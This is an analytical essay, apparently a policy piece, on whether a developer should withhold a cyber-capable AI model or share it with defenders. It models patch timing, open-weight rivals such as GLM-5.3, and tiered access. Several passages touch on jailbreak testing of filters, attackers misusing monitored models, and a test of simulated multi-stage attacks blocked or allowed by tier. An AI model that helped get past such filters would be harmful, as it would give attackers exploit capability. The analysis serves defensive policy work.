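Four months is a plausible average for widely used software. Mondaq's *Be Prepared* (2026) dates Calif's discovery of the PHP flaws to 1 August, and the repair came out on 21 October, so most users had nothing to install for 81 days. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* says that many organisations still normally take 30 to 60 days to deal with critical flaws. Many open-source projects were slower. By late August, maintainers had fixed about a sixth of the flaws Anthropic had reported. If those reports had been waiting ten weeks on average, a constant rate of repair would mean that a fix takes about a year.

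Faster repairs help much more than a longer hold. When attackers need five months, halving the average repair time from four months to two raises the chance from 52% to 70%. Extending the six-month window forever raises it only to 56%. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) likewise argues that the speed at which an organisation can change its systems limits defenders more than access to models does. But rushed repairs have drawbacks. According to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), the US Director of National Intelligence linked an outage of an internal National Security Agency system to urgent patching.

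The formula assumes that repairs and attackers' progress are independent and that each has a constant rate, but real repairs take some minimum time. If every repair took exactly four months, the chance would be 45% instead of 52% against the faster attackers, and 73% instead of 65% against the slower ones. The formula also leaves out that a published repair helps attackers find the flaw, so it is probably too optimistic about users who install repairs late. Cisco data in FedTech's *Cisco* (2026) show the average time from disclosure to attack falling from about 63 days in 2018 to less than a day in many cases.

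The formula also shows why a developer shouldn't rely on a date chosen in advance. If there are many defenders who take four months on average to finish, and attackers take five on average to get a substitute, the first month of a hold protects about 20% of the defenders. At the start, the developer should expect the seventh month to protect only about 1.4% of them, because by then most will have finished and attackers will probably have a substitute. If the developer reaches the seventh month and still sees no comparable model, it should expect that month to protect about 4.5% of the original group. That is more than the original plan implied but still much less than in the first month, and defenders without access are still waiting.

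### Wide access or a chosen few?

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that developers should make their best closed models widely available for security work and rely on monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. In Saxe's view, defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before they ship it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so they have less reason to adopt AI quickly. Attackers who do want AI will avoid models that a company monitors and use open-weight models, which are only a few months behind.

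Those few months are the defenders' head start. When Saxe wrote, on 1 July, the open model GLM-5.2 could not build a complete exploit for any of the 41 browser flaws in government tests, so an attacker who wanted that skill had good reason to risk using a monitored model. A Chinese state-sponsored group had already taken that risk with Claude in 2025. Saxe's argument became much stronger at the end of August, when attackers could download GLM-5.3. The argument also depends on monitoring that catches misuse before an attacker gets a working exploit.

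OpenAI objects mainly to how Anthropic chose its partners. When OpenAI launched its vetting programme in February, it expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and gave this as a reason to equip defenders early. In April it justified its preference for automated identity checks by arguing that the danger depends on who uses a model and how, as well as on the model itself.

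Personal selection does put small organisations at a disadvantage. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and a small water company is unlikely to get access that way. But an identity check doesn't show what someone plans to do. OpenAI accepted this in practice when it started GPT-5.4-Cyber with a limited group and warned that it might restrict customers whose use it couldn't see.

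Anthropic made wider release conditional on better filters, and in April it said it would first try new ones on a less dangerous Opus model. A careless rival's actions can't satisfy this condition, which is an advantage. But the condition doesn't cover what happens if the filters are never good enough, or if a rival releases open weights first. It is also hard for outsiders to check. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop strong enough safeguards, and a week later it released Fable 5.

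### Degrees of access

A developer can give different defenders different levels of access, rather than releasing a model only to a chosen few or to everyone. The level can depend on how dangerous the capability is, how well the defender can protect it from theft, and how many people depend on the defender's work. The maker of an operating system might get the model with almost no filters. An independent researcher might be allowed to use it to build an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan an attack on a named company. A school or a small hospital with no security staff gains more from a supplier that uses the model on its behalf than from direct access.

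Anthropic moved in this direction in August, when its scanning product for business customers began to run on Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. A scanner that reports flaws in a customer's code gives an attacker less to misuse than open-ended access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, which addresses slow repairs more directly than access does.

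In October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its older vetting programme and created three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of how the tiers differ. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-stage attacks, five times each.

| Access | Who can get it | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
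|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Anyone | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | Organisations that attack systems with permission | 0 of 50 | 34 |

A third tier, Specialized, is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic vets these organisations together with the US government. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within days, while Red Team reviews may take weeks.

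The test shows that a developer can loosen its filters for some users without loosening them for everyone. All ten tasks were attacks, so the test didn't measure how often the Defense tier blocks legitimate work. That rate would matter more to a team in an emergency, as Hugging Face was in July.

### Signs that a hold should change

Commey recommends tying early access to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, and reviewing the decision when new foreign model weights appear, the cost of running a model falls sharply, promised repairs don't arrive, or something else important changes. These recommendations and the formula above suggest some practical rules.

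| What the developer observes | What it should do |
|---|---|
| No comparable model exists, its filters still fail tests, and selected defenders are making repairs | Continue to withhold |
| A rival's release is weeks away, and qualified defenders are waiting for access | Admit more defenders now |
| Its filters survive serious outside testing | Make a guarded release and keep the most dangerous tasks for vetted users |
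| Anyone can download a model that does a task equally well | Stop blocking that task for vetted defenders |
| Opportunists can also use that model cheaply | Ease the public filters on the task |
| Selected defenders have stopped making progress | Pay for help with repairs, or admit others |

Admitting more defenders becomes less risky as a rival's release approaches. Suppose a developer learns that a rival will publish weights in two months. If repairs take four months on average, a defender admitted today has a 39% chance of finishing before the release, while one admitted on release day has no head start. Each new user might leak access, but a leak could now shorten the head start by at most two months.

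Imperfect filters also do less harm to defenders when rivals are close. Suppose attackers would need 20 months on average to get past the filters on a guarded release, which adds 0.6 to their yearly rate of finding a substitute. If they would otherwise need about 13 months to find one, a defender's chance of finishing in time, with no end date, falls from 76% to 66%. If they would need only five months, it falls from 56% to 50%. In return, everyone else can use the model for ordinary work. The 20 months is an assumption, though, and a developer would need outside testing to estimate the true figure.

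A rival's release of a model with filters is a weaker reason to stop withholding than a release of open weights, so the developer should test the rival's filters before loosening its own.

### Mythos Preview in April, June and September

In April 2026 nearly every consideration favoured withholding Mythos Preview. No other known model could match its work on browser exploits, Anthropic had no filters it trusted, and maintainers had barely begun repairs. Anthropic's forecast of six to 18 months also left enough time for withholding the model to be useful.

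The number of defenders admitted is easier to criticise. With repairs averaging four months, an organisation admitted on 7 April had about a 69% chance of finishing before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, compared with about 51% for one admitted on 2 June. Anthropic required the new organisations to meet security standards first, which takes time, but admitting them sooner would have helped them more than any extension of the hold.

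By 9 June, conditions had changed enough to justify releasing Fable 5 with safeguards. Outside testers had spent thousands of hours on its filters without finding a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5. Anthropic was right to limit the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected defenders, because no public model could yet match Mythos Preview at building browser exploits.

The June arrangement still left many defenders with too little access. Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the filters might divert some legitimate security work from Fable 5. The company was working on a programme to decide who else could use Mythos 5 but gave no date. Until then, a competent security team outside Project Glasswing could get reduced filtering only on weaker Claude models. Anthropic should have widened vetted access when it released Fable 5.

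In September, anyone with enough hardware could use GLM-5.3 to build browser exploits. Withholding that capability from legitimate security teams no longer held back states or organised criminals, so Anthropic had little reason to keep those teams waiting. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying for the newer Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day it came out, through a programme open to vetted individuals and organisations. The full set of access tiers followed on 6 October, 39 days after Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights.

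Anthropic still had good reason to stop the general public from building exploits with its models, because opportunists couldn't easily run GLM-5.3 themselves. It also had reason to restrict Mythos 5, which was well ahead of GLM-5.3 according to Z.ai's own figures. Publishing the weights of Mythos Preview would have been a mistake even then, because Anthropic could never have taken them back. GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview at exploiting one browser engine, but that is weak evidence about GLM-5.3's other abilities.
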